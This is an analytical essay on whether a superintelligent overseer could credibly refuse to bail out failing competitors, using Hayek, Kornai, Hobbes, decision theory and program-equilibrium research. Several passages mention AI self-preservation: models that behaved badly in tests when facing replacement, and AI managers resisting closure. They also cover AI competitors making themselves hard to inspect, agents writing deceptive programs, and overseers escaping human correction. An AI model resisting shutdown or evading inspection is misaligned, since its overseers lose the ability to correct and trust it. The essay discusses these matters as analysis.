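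Hayek also objected that the board could set prices only for broad classes of goods, so a manager would gain nothing from knowing where to find a good local bargain. He added that ships, buildings and much machinery have no standard price because firms make them to order. To price them, the board would have to check the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer.

Hayek granted that there was "no logical impossibility" in a directing body that knew everything and could change every price at once by the right amount, but he thought no actual organisation could come close. A superintelligence with sensors in every warehouse might come close, and it could give each load of timber its own price.

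Lange's rules also make losses hard to interpret. If a factory pays 100 a year for its building and 5 for each table it makes, under the third rule it sells tables at 5 and loses 100 every year, however well its manager runs it. Somebody has to cover that loss. A fixed payment of 100 could keep the budget constraint hard, but covering whatever the factory lost would soften it. Hayek thought industries whose costs fall as they expand raised questions difficult enough for a separate article.

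Hayek made a deeper objection in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. Competition is how people find out which goods are available, how they can be used and what they cost, but economists had been treating these as known facts. Much of what people know is an ability to notice opportunities. They could not write this ability down for an official, and they use it only when prices show them where to look. A workshop owner may not discover that she can make a good chair from scrap wood until timber becomes expensive.

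Hayek valued competition because it discovers things nobody yet knows, so his reason would not apply to an overseer that already knew everything. He wrote that it would be "patently absurd" to hold a contest whose winner we already knew, and that a mind with full information could choose whatever combination of goods it liked and distribute them as it saw fit. He also noted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things, because that would require already knowing what there was to discover. This suggests that an overseer that stopped holding contests because it felt sure of the results could not learn what it had missed. It could test its predictions by forecasting the results of a few contests and then holding them anyway.

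### Whether computers and AI change the debate

In *The Computer and the Market*, written shortly before his death in 1965 and published in 1967, Lange said he would now answer Hayek by putting the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. That deals with the difficulty of solving the equations, but Hayek's main objection was that nobody had the numbers to put into them.

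Modern AI might help with that as well. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn local know-how into data that a central office can collect and process, which could make central control more efficient than it used to be. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela had replied to earlier claims of this kind in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), arguing that the relevant knowledge arises only as people trade property, so no computer can gather it beforehand. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), Boettke, Candela and Truitt trace the dispute, which they consider still relevant, to Ludwig von Mises's 1920 article.

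The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. A machine could record how a joiner judges whether wood is dry, since the joiner already knows it, but not whether people will like a kind of table that nobody has made, because no such fact exists yet. A superintelligence might predict the answer by simulating the buyers and the rival makers in detail. But it would then be running the competition inside a computer, and if the simulated people had feelings, it would have losers to care about there too.

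### When knowledge removes the problem

An overseer that can recognise a poor workshop before funding it does not have to threaten anyone with closure. It rejects the 40 per cent of projects that are poor and funds the rest. Welfare per potential project is then 0.48, which the ministry could reach only if managers believed its threats. But an overseer that knows this much would learn little from letting workshops compete.

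Even imperfect knowledge would remove most of the loss. If the overseer recognises nine out of ten poor projects and funds and rescues the others, welfare is 0.464. Rejecting a good project by mistake does more harm, because it forgoes 0.8, while funding and rescuing a poor one loses 0.4. If the overseer also rejects a tenth of the good projects, welfare falls to 0.416, which is still higher than the 0.32 that results when the overseer has no information and managers expect rescue.

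The managers' own knowledge matters as much as the overseer's.

| Who can recognise a poor project at the start | Best policy for the overseer | Welfare per potential project |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer and the manager | Turn poor projects down | 0.48 |
| Only the manager | Convince her that it would close them | 0.48 if she believes it, 0.32 if she expects rescue |
| Nobody | Fund every project and finish the poor ones | 0.32 |

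When nobody can recognise a poor project, a threat of closure deters no one, because managers don't know whether it applies to them. If the overseer closed the poor projects anyway, welfare would be only 0.08. Expected rescue therefore attracts poor projects only when competitors know something about themselves that the overseer does not. In a new branch of physics, where neither the research teams nor the overseer can guess which approach will work, the expectation of rescue need not attract hopeless proposals. The teams might still work less hard, as the directors of the two furniture factories did.

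Kornai doubted that even a planner with perfect information could get managers to keep costs down. Whether it could depends on whether it can also see how hard they work. In the example based on Schaffer's model, the manager neglected work that would have taken effort worth 2 to her, because she knew the centre would pay to save the output. A superintelligence might notice the neglect immediately and could take 3 from her pay, which is enough to make her do the work. It would have no reason to back out of this penalty, because the 3 goes to somebody else rather than being lost, whereas abandoning the output would waste 6. But this requires constant surveillance, and an overseer that cared about managers would have to count how much they disliked it.

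### Competitors as intelligent as the overseer

A superintelligence that can accurately judge any human manager might not be able to judge another superintelligence. It could copy the other system's program and records, but working out how the system would behave might take as much computing as letting it run. In the workshop example, inspecting every applicant would raise welfare from 0.32 to 0.48, so it is worth doing only if each inspection uses resources worth less than 0.16 in welfare. A competitor that wants to hide something can make itself take more resources to inspect.

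Such a competitor would also be better than a human manager at predicting the overseer. It could calculate what the overseer would prefer after a loss, so it would not need years of precedents to learn that losers survive. It could then make its own closure more damaging, for example by installing machines that nobody else can use or selling to customers who would take years to switch. These are more elaborate versions of what Segal's monopolist did when it refused a free investment in order to get a subsidy.

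All this assumes that competitors want something different from the overseer. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could also form if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to share the same basic values. Partial agreement can be enough to keep poor projects away. The manager of a poor workshop gains 0.3 if the overseer rescues it, while everyone else together loses 0.7. She will not apply if she gives other people's welfare more than about 43 per cent of the weight she gives her own. An overseer that could choose the values of the AI systems competing under it could prevent much of the problem this way, though it would have to be sure it had succeeded.

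### An overseer that is never short of money

Money does not limit a singleton the way it limits a bank. A singleton that controls taxation and ownership can credit a failing competitor's account, and the competitor keeps even its own revenue only because the singleton respects property. But a rescue still uses energy, materials, land and computing time that others could have used.

As these become more plentiful, rescue costs less, but so does funding a poor project in the first place. A poor workshop uses two units of capital, each worth 1 elsewhere, and produces benefits worth 1.6. We now vary the value of a unit elsewhere and keep the value of closure at 0.

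| Value of a unit of capital elsewhere | Does the overseer rescue? | Result of starting and finishing the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | No | It would lose 1.8 |
| 1.0 | Yes | It loses 0.4 |
| 0.9 | Yes | It loses 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Yes | It gains 0.6 |

Below 0.8, the workshop is worth funding from the start, and the overseer has no reason to regret the rescue. So great wealth makes refusals less believable but also less necessary. This does not apply to things that stay scarce however rich the world becomes, such as land in a particular valley, first place in a contest or a share of political power. If a failing competitor holds one of these, rescuing it keeps out a better competitor.

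The number of competitors might also grow faster than the resources. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, becomes so powerful that it is in practice a world government. Forethought calls this speculative but worth taking seriously. It recommends giving each member country a fixed number of votes, because digital citizens could multiply so fast that a country might otherwise seize power by creating more of them.

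Guaranteed rescue would create a similar incentive to make copies. If an AI competitor copied itself once a year and so did each copy, there would be 1,024 of them after ten years. Even if the world's resources grew by 50 per cent a year, they would be only about 58 times larger, so the resources per system would fall to about an eighteenth. The overseer could limit copying, or give each original competitor a fixed guarantee that its copies would have to share. Forethought proposes something close to the second option for votes, although its note does not discuss rescue. Shares could eventually become very unequal per head, a drawback Forethought also sees in fixed votes.

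The overseer's resources would also be limited if several AI systems of similar strength emerged instead of a singleton. The weaker systems could combine against the leader, and an overseer that spent heavily on rescues might fall behind its rivals. A singleton could make wasteful rescues without that risk.

### Counting everyone who gains or loses

An overseer that gives everyone's welfare full weight is well above the one-third weight at which it starts to rescue the poor workshop. But it would also subtract the losses a rescue causes rivals, which a human ministry tends to overlook. If the poor workshop closed, a rival might take over its customers and skilled workers, which might be worth 0.7 to the rival and the people it would hire. The external effect of rescue is then 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and rescue is worth −0.1, so the overseer closes the workshop.

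A superintelligence could estimate such gains without waiting for anyone to protest, and it would not keep a workshop open to spare an official embarrassment or return a favour. So it could well close some competitors that a human government would save. If it cared about everyone, it would rescue a competitor only if the competitor's survival were worth more, counting everyone, than the resources it would take.

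Hayek thought that concern for losers could not become a general policy. In his lecture he argued that "social justice" had in practice meant protecting some groups from a fall in their accustomed standard of living. Protecting every group this way would destroy the market order, because even keeping average income where it is may require some people to become poorer. This is a strong objection to guaranteeing everyone's present position, but it does not rule out a minimum income for everyone, which Hayek supported elsewhere. An overseer could let a rich furniture maker fall to that minimum and still make sure that nobody went hungry.

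### Closing a firm, a town or an AI system

A firm does not suffer when it closes, and the overseer can protect the people in it without keeping the firm going.

Communities are harder to close, because their members often value the community as well as the income it provides. Between 1954 and 1975 the Newfoundland government paid households to leave about 300 small coastal settlements, and some 30,000 people moved. They got better access to schools and hospitals and help with moving, but a payment to each household could not replace the village they had shared.

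Towns and regions can compete without an authority that closes them, if people are free to leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* calls this foot voting, and objects that a world government would close off opportunities for it. A singleton could let people move freely between the societies within it, but nobody could leave the singleton itself. If it paid support to people rather than to towns, a badly run town would lose money with each person who left. The town's budget constraint would be fairly hard even though every resident had a secure income. The last residents would still suffer as the town emptied, and they would often be the people least able to move.

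AI systems raise a further question if some of them are *moral patients*, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any current system is one. Forethought says that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent digital minds, animals, or people not yet born.

The overseer can separate such a system from its failing project in ways that are impossible with a person. It could delete the system, store it and perhaps run it again later, give it different work, or retrain it until it had different aims. Deletion might be like death, and storage might be like sleep, or like death if nobody ever runs the system again. Reassignment might do no harm, but thorough retraining might destroy the system the overseer meant to protect. It is unclear whether stopping one of a thousand running copies would kill anyone.

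The answer can determine whether the overseer rescues the workshop. Suppose an AI system manages the poor workshop, the overseer has already protected the workers and suppliers, and the machines would sell for 0.5. Rescue is worth 0.2, as before.

| What closure means for the AI manager | Its gain or loss | Value of closure | Overseer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, if that is a serious harm | −3 | −2.5 | Rescue |
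| A pause that costs it some good experiences | −0.2 | 0.3 | Closure |
| Other work that it likes as much as not managing a workshop | 0 | 0.5 | Closure |

Storing a copy of a system costs very little compared with running it. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. A system that expects to be stored or given other work may have less reason to resist closure, and the overseer has less reason to spare it.

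But closure then deters the system less, just as a payment on closure made the workshop manager more willing to apply. The overseer would have to respond to failure by taking away something else the system values, such as computing time or responsibility for later projects, without seriously harming it.

Owners could also exploit the overseer's concern. Closing a workshop doesn't hurt its machines if they are ordinary tools. But if the owner replaces them with AI systems that would suffer badly from being switched off, an overseer that counts their suffering has a strong reason to keep the workshop open. To prevent this, the overseer would have to control which minds competitors may create, as well as what happens to them after a failure.

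## Could a superintelligence bind itself not to rescue?

A superintelligence that foresaw such tricks would have good reason to want competitors to believe its refusals. In the workshop example, that belief raises welfare per potential project from 0.32 to 0.48, but the overseer would still gain 0.6 by rescuing a workshop that had failed. It therefore needs a way to keep a resolution it will later want to break. Philosophers, historians and computer scientists have studied this kind of self-binding in kings, travellers and computer programs. All applications of their work to rescues in this section are inferences.

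### The sovereign who can release himself

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a supreme ruler cannot bind himself, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A sovereign who makes the laws can also repeal them, so he can escape any law that troubles him, and Hobbes considers someone who can be free whenever he likes to be free already.

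On Hobbes's account, custom can't bind a sovereign, because a long-standing practice has the force of law only while the sovereign silently consents to it. Judges can't bind him either, because he appoints them and they have to interpret the law as he means it. So an overseer that had refused rescues for a century and had a court to apply its rule could still rescue the next workshop.

English kings' promises to repay loans did eventually become credible, in large part because other people bound them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how James I borrowed about £100,000 in 1617 for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew it. They did not get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast found that a king's need to keep a good reputation so he could borrow again was seldom enough to keep him honest. A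 king fighting for survival cared little about future loans. Some rulers also turned on their old lenders when they found new ones, as Edward I did when he confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a new tax, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented people with wealth to lose, and it could credibly threaten to remove him because two kings had already lost their thrones. In return, Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to pay his debts. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

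North and Weingast think the English opposition would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. A singleton, unlike the Crown, has the equivalent of such an army, because by Bostrom's definition it can defeat any threat to its supremacy.

On the other hand, a singleton has no wars to survive, so it can care about its reputation. In the earlier example, an overseer could keep a reputation for refusing if it valued each year's welfare at more than about 0.79 times the previous year's. At 0.99 times, the future gains from its reputation would be worth about 15.8, enough to outweigh a temptation 26 times as large as that of rescuing one failed workshop. The temptation to rescue a very large competitor could still be too great.

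A king's promise to repay also differs from an overseer's threat to close a failing competitor, because the king's lenders wanted him to keep his word and complained when he didn't. The competitor would be delighted if the overseer broke its word, and the people who gain from a refusal to rescue seldom know it.

### Independence that the overseer can take back

A singleton that controls taxation and territory can take back any money or powers it has given to independent lenders, regions or delegates. Suppose overruling an independent lender would do damage worth 5, because people would stop trusting every other independent body. The overseer would not overrule the lender to gain 0.6 from rescuing one workshop, but it would do so to gain 6 from rescuing ten that failed together. A lender can therefore remain independent in ordinary years and still be overruled in a general slump, which gives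 competitors another reason to take the same risks.

An overseer can also leave a check in place and change who operates it. In the 1680s the English Crown gave many boroughs new charters that took the vote away from much of the opposition. Those boroughs then sent 104 members to Parliament, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party opposed to the king.

Designers could instead divide power inside the singleton from the start. In England after 1688, anyone seeking a private benefit at public expense needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. Three AI systems could likewise each hold a veto over rescues. But if all three cared about everyone and judged case by case, each would value the rescue of the workshop at 0.6 and none would object. Vetoes restrain an overseer only if the systems holding them have different interests or decide differently.

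### Choosing a policy instead of a case

The overseer might change how it makes decisions. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen contrasts two ways of dealing with a future temptation. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the temptation and makes it impossible to give in, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even when another action looks better at the time. McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better because they don't have to spend resources on restraining themselves. Resolution may be the only method available to a singleton, since no one else is strong enough to restrain it.

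David Gauthier defended a similar view but later set a stricter test. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that an agent should carry out a plan only if it expects to do better by doing so than if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping a promise often passes this test, but carrying out a threat that has failed to deter usually doesn't.

Whether refusing to rescue a workshop passes Gauthier's test depends on what counts as the plan. A threat against one manager fails because closing her failed workshop brings 0, whereas an overseer that had never threatened her would now gain 0.6 from a rescue. A policy for all potential projects passes because it brings 0.48, compared with 0.32 without it. An overseer could therefore accept the test and still refuse rescues, provided that it judges the policy as a whole.

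*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her 1,000 dollars afterwards. Paying gains him nothing once he is in town, but if he would refuse for that reason, she leaves him in the desert. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were settling what its way of deciding produces everywhere, including in other people's predictions, so the traveller pays. An overseer following the theory would refuse to rescue a failed workshop, because managers predict its way of deciding when they consider applying.

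William MacAskill objects, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that the theory can require an agent to accept a terrible loss even after the prediction has been made and nothing can change it. The overseer is in that position once a workshop has failed. But the dispute is about what is rational, and the makers of a machine could build it to follow functional decision theory or a rival. Discipline depends on how the machine decides and whether the managers know this.

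If managers can't predict the overseer, even functional decision theory gives it no reason to refuse. Suppose some managers with poor projects predict it correctly, while the rest expect rescue whatever it does. Refusal keeps the first group away, but the others apply, and the overseer closes their workshops at a loss of 1.0 each. With the workshop figures, refusal is better than rescue only if more than 60 per cent of managers with poor projects can predict the overseer.

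An experiment with language models shows why a caring agent might nevertheless want a policy. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player receives an endowment that it can keep or split equally with another player, who has no say. Each player's strategy is a short document that everyone can read, and a language model works out from both documents what the first player does. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a player who already has many, so splitting always produces more total welfare. A player who wanted to maximize total welfare and judged each decision separately would always split.

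When the authors who cared about total welfare all submitted a document that always splits, some self-interested authors responded with documents that exploited it. This choice ranked eighth of nine by total welfare, ahead only of always keeping everything. The best documents set conditions, such as splitting only with recipients who would split in return.

Glass tested a small set of strategies, and its players take turns holding the endowment, whereas a singleton would never be the one asking. The result supports the idea that a caring overseer would gain by binding itself, but it can't show how an overseer could do so, because the game's rules prevent players from departing from their documents after others have read them.

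### Letting competitors read the decision procedure

A machine might be able to let others inspect how it makes decisions, which human officials can't do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied what this openness could achieve in games where each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

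Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Both get 3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither switches.

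*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that conditional code can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's own equilibria "very brittle". These equilibria depend on the programs being exact copies, so changing one comment in the code is enough to break the match. They study programs that run the other program to see what it does, so two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Other researchers use programs that cooperate only if they can find a proof that the other will cooperate.

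Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that the "programs" can also be company bylaws or government constitutions. They extend the theory to players who get only partial information about each other, ranging from a player who reads the whole program to one who learns nothing, which makes it an ordinary game. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

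Refusing a rescue requires less than this, because only the managers have to read the overseer's decision procedure. The overseer would publish it, and a manager with a poor project would see that her project would be closed. She doesn't have to be certain of this, since she stays away if she thinks the chance of rescue is below 40 per cent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 short programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2 per cent when they had also scrambled the other names. Models did worse on programs that involved chance. Newer models may well do better, but competitors would find a superintelligence's way of deciding far harder to read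 than a short script.

Whether a reading that is 88 per cent accurate deters the manager from applying depends on what she believed before she read the program. If she thought rescue and closure equally likely, a reading of "closure" lowers her estimate of the chance of rescue to 12 per cent, and she doesn't apply. But if she knew the overseer to be very kind and put the chance of rescue at 90 per cent, the same reading lowers it only to about 55 per cent, and she still applies. To deter her, the reading would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time. (These figures assume that readers mistake rescue for closure as often as the reverse.) An overseer that people think is kinder therefore has to give them clearer evidence that it will refuse.

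The published procedure could also mislead its readers. In another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents told to deceive wrote programs containing feints, although they did not do much better than their opponents. A manager would have to check that the overseer uses the procedure it published.

A deeper difficulty is that the overseer could replace its procedure after a manager has read it, just as Hobbes's sovereign can repeal a law. In these games the programs run once the players have exchanged them, but a workshop may fail years after its manager read the procedure.

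In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) deal with delay by adding an outside enforcer. Their language-model agents need each other's chips to cross a coloured board, and in one version they can promise to pay for a partner's later moves and then refuse. Contracts negotiated in advance could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, but the game's software carried out the transfers. A singleton would control the software that enforced its promises, so competitors also have to read the rules by which the overseer can change its own procedure.

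### Fixing the rule so that it lasts

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years, and possibly for trillions. The institution could store many exact copies of its AI systems, compare them to catch errors, and ask the original versions what a rule meant. This weakens Hobbes's argument about interpretation, because the judges would not need to follow the ruler's latest wishes.

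Locking in the overseer's values would not stop it from rescuing. An overseer that always cared about everyone and judged case by case would still value the rescue at 0.6 in a million years. To bind itself, it would have to lock in the policy of refusing, or a way of deciding that leads to that policy.

Suppose that a change of policy required the agreement of a hundred separate systems, each of which followed the refusal policy and could defend itself. No part of the singleton could then release the whole from that policy. Hobbes's argument would fail, because it depends on the sovereign being able to repeal any law when he likes. However, nobody could correct a mistake in the policy either.

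By contrast, Forethought recommends that the project that builds the first AGI adopt explicitly interim rules and a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years, because people will understand world government better once they have thought longer and had help from AI. A temporary rule against rescue can still be useful, but it works less well in its last years. If the rule ends after ten years, a manager who starts a poor workshop in the ninth may expect it to fail after the rule has ended, when the overseer could rescue it. The overseer could respond by promising that workshops started under the rule will stay under it even if the rule later changes, but it would still need a way to make that promise binding.

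### The price of refusal

In the original example only poor projects fail, so refusing rescue costs nothing if managers believe the refusal. In practice good projects fail too, and no published source calculates what refusal would then cost. The following calculation extends the invented workshop figures.

Let *d* be the share of good projects that fail through bad luck. Suppose that after the first year these look exactly like poor projects, and would bring the same benefits if rescued. An unlucky project then loses 0.4 if the overseer rescues it and 1.0 if the overseer closes it. Since 60 per cent of potential projects are good, closing the unlucky ones costs 0.6 × *d* × 0.6 = 0.36*d* more than rescuing them. Keeping the poor projects away saves 0.16. Refusing therefore beats rescuing by

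0.16 − 0.36*d*

per potential project, and refusal is better while *d* is below about 44 per cent.

With these figures, 44 per cent happens also to be the point at which workshops stop being worth funding under either policy. If 80 per cent of potential projects were good, refusal would deter fewer poor projects and hurt more unlucky ones. It would then be better only while *d* was below about 17 per cent, and above that level rescuing everyone could still be well worthwhile.

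An overseer that can bind itself to refuse rescues can also bind itself to a milder policy. The table again assumes that 60 per cent of projects are good, and that managers believe whatever the overseer has announced.

| Policy | Welfare per potential project | If *d* is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue every failure | 0.32 − 0.72*d* | 0.176 |
| Refuse every failure | 0.48 − 1.08*d* | 0.264 |
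| Rescue 35 per cent of failures by lot | 0.48 − 0.954*d* | 0.289 |
| Rescue only those that failed through bad luck | 0.48 − 0.72*d* | 0.336 |

The last policy is the best, but it requires the overseer to distinguish bad luck from a poor project, though not perfectly. Managers with poor projects stay away as long as fewer than 40 per cent of them could pass as unlucky. If the managers were AI systems with readable programs, the overseer might check whether a manager's program would have applied with a project it knew to be poor, and rescue only managers whose programs would not have.

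The overseer has to judge whether a failure was bad luck when the loss has already happened and it would like to rescue everyone. If it decided case by case, it could persuade itself that almost every failure was bad luck. An overseer that really chose by policy would be as strict about the evidence as it had planned to be.

### Disasters that nobody foresaw

A strict refusal looks foolish after an earthquake that destroys half the workshops in a region. The overseer could make an exception for earthquakes in advance without weakening discipline much. If an earthquake happens in 2 per cent of years and the overseer rescues every workshop it damages, a manager's chance of rescue rises by at most 2 percentage points, far below the 40 that would make a poor project attractive. This works for events that competitors can't cause or choose to be exposed to. An exception for a collapse in the timber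 market would weaken discipline more, because workshops could all bet on timber and fail together.

No list can cover disasters that nobody has thought of. A policy-based overseer can handle these better than a fixed rule can, because it can ask what it would have wanted managers to expect about such an event. A new plant disease that ruins every stock of wood would probably qualify for rescue, but wooden tables going out of fashion would not.

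However, the more the policy relies on such judgements, the harder it is for managers to verify. Glass had three language models judge the same nine documents. They agreed on most of the 81 decisions, and all the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a document counted as helping exploiters. An overseer's exceptions would be largely borderline cases. The overseer could publish its judgements on thousands of imagined disasters, which would help managers predict its decisions without giving the overseer a complete list to follow.

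### People who can overrule the machine

The overseer's resolve not to rescue may not be enough if people can change the overseer. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people change it or shut it down, and many want advanced systems to be corrigible in case their makers have made a mistake. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement would give the governing board of the first AGI project ultimate authority over its AI, including over changes to the AI's constitution. The AI's refusal to rescue would then last only as long as the board supported it.

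Suppose the machine always refuses to rescue failed workshops, and their workers and managers appeal to the board. Managers with poor projects still stay away if the board overrules the machine in 30 per cent of cases, but they apply if it does so in half. With the original figures and no bad luck, half of the poor workshops then get their second year and the rest close. Welfare falls to 0.20, compared with 0.32 when the machine rescues everyone, because the board overrules the machine often enough to encourage poor projects but not often enough to finish them all.

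Removing the board's power to correct the machine would be drastic, because the board might need that power to stop the machine from doing serious harm. A more modest option is to let the board change the rules for future workshops or shut the machine down, but not decide what happens to a workshop that has already failed. A board that can retrain the machine could get around this restriction, but it would have to act openly and change the policy for everyone, which would be harder to justify to the public than a single exception made out of sympathy.

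People could also help enforce refusals. North and Weingast credit Parliament's success partly to the wealth holders it represented, who could veto changes that would hurt them. If a rescue needed the consent of representatives of the people who would pay for it, a machine inclined to rescue could not approve it alone. Human control would then provide the separate interests that three identical AI systems lack. But this would work only if the representatives resisted protests from the failed workshop's workers.

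### Whether a caring overseer should refuse the unlucky

If refusal works as intended, managers with poor projects never apply, so the overseer closes only workshops whose managers had good projects and bad luck. With *d* at 20 per cent, that is 12 in every 100 potential projects. The overseer could have gained 0.6 by rescuing each one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule-worship" for keeping a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good, and a caring overseer that refuses these rescues seems open to the same charge.

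The overseer can answer that its policy does more good than the alternative, both on average and in cases that nobody sees. Refusing rescues keeps away 40 poor projects in every 100, each of which would have lost 0.4. If managers can predict that the overseer will break the policy for the 12 unlucky workshops, those 40 will come back. Smart's charge is stronger if managers can't predict it, because one secret exception would then help somebody without encouraging any poor projects. Refusing to save a workshop also doesn't have to leave anyone destitute if the overseer has already arranged to protect the people in it.

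People may still have doubts about building an AI that can carry out a painful threat because the policy is useful. It could do the same in worse cases than a failed workshop, especially if it misjudged the policy. Its makers might prefer an overseer that is unable to refuse a rescue, and accept the resulting waste. Or they could allow it to refuse only when the result is the closure of an organisation, and forbid it to apply the same reasoning to serious harm.

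The answer can depend on how serious the harm is. Suppose that closing a workshop means deleting an AI manager, and that this is as bad as the loss of 3 considered earlier. An unlucky project now loses 3.8 if the overseer closes it and still loses 0.4 if the overseer rescues it. Refusing beats rescuing by 0.16 − 2.04*d*, so refusing is better only if fewer than about 8 per cent of good projects fail through bad luck. If the overseer can store the manager or give it other work instead, the limit rises back towards 44 per cent or beyond.
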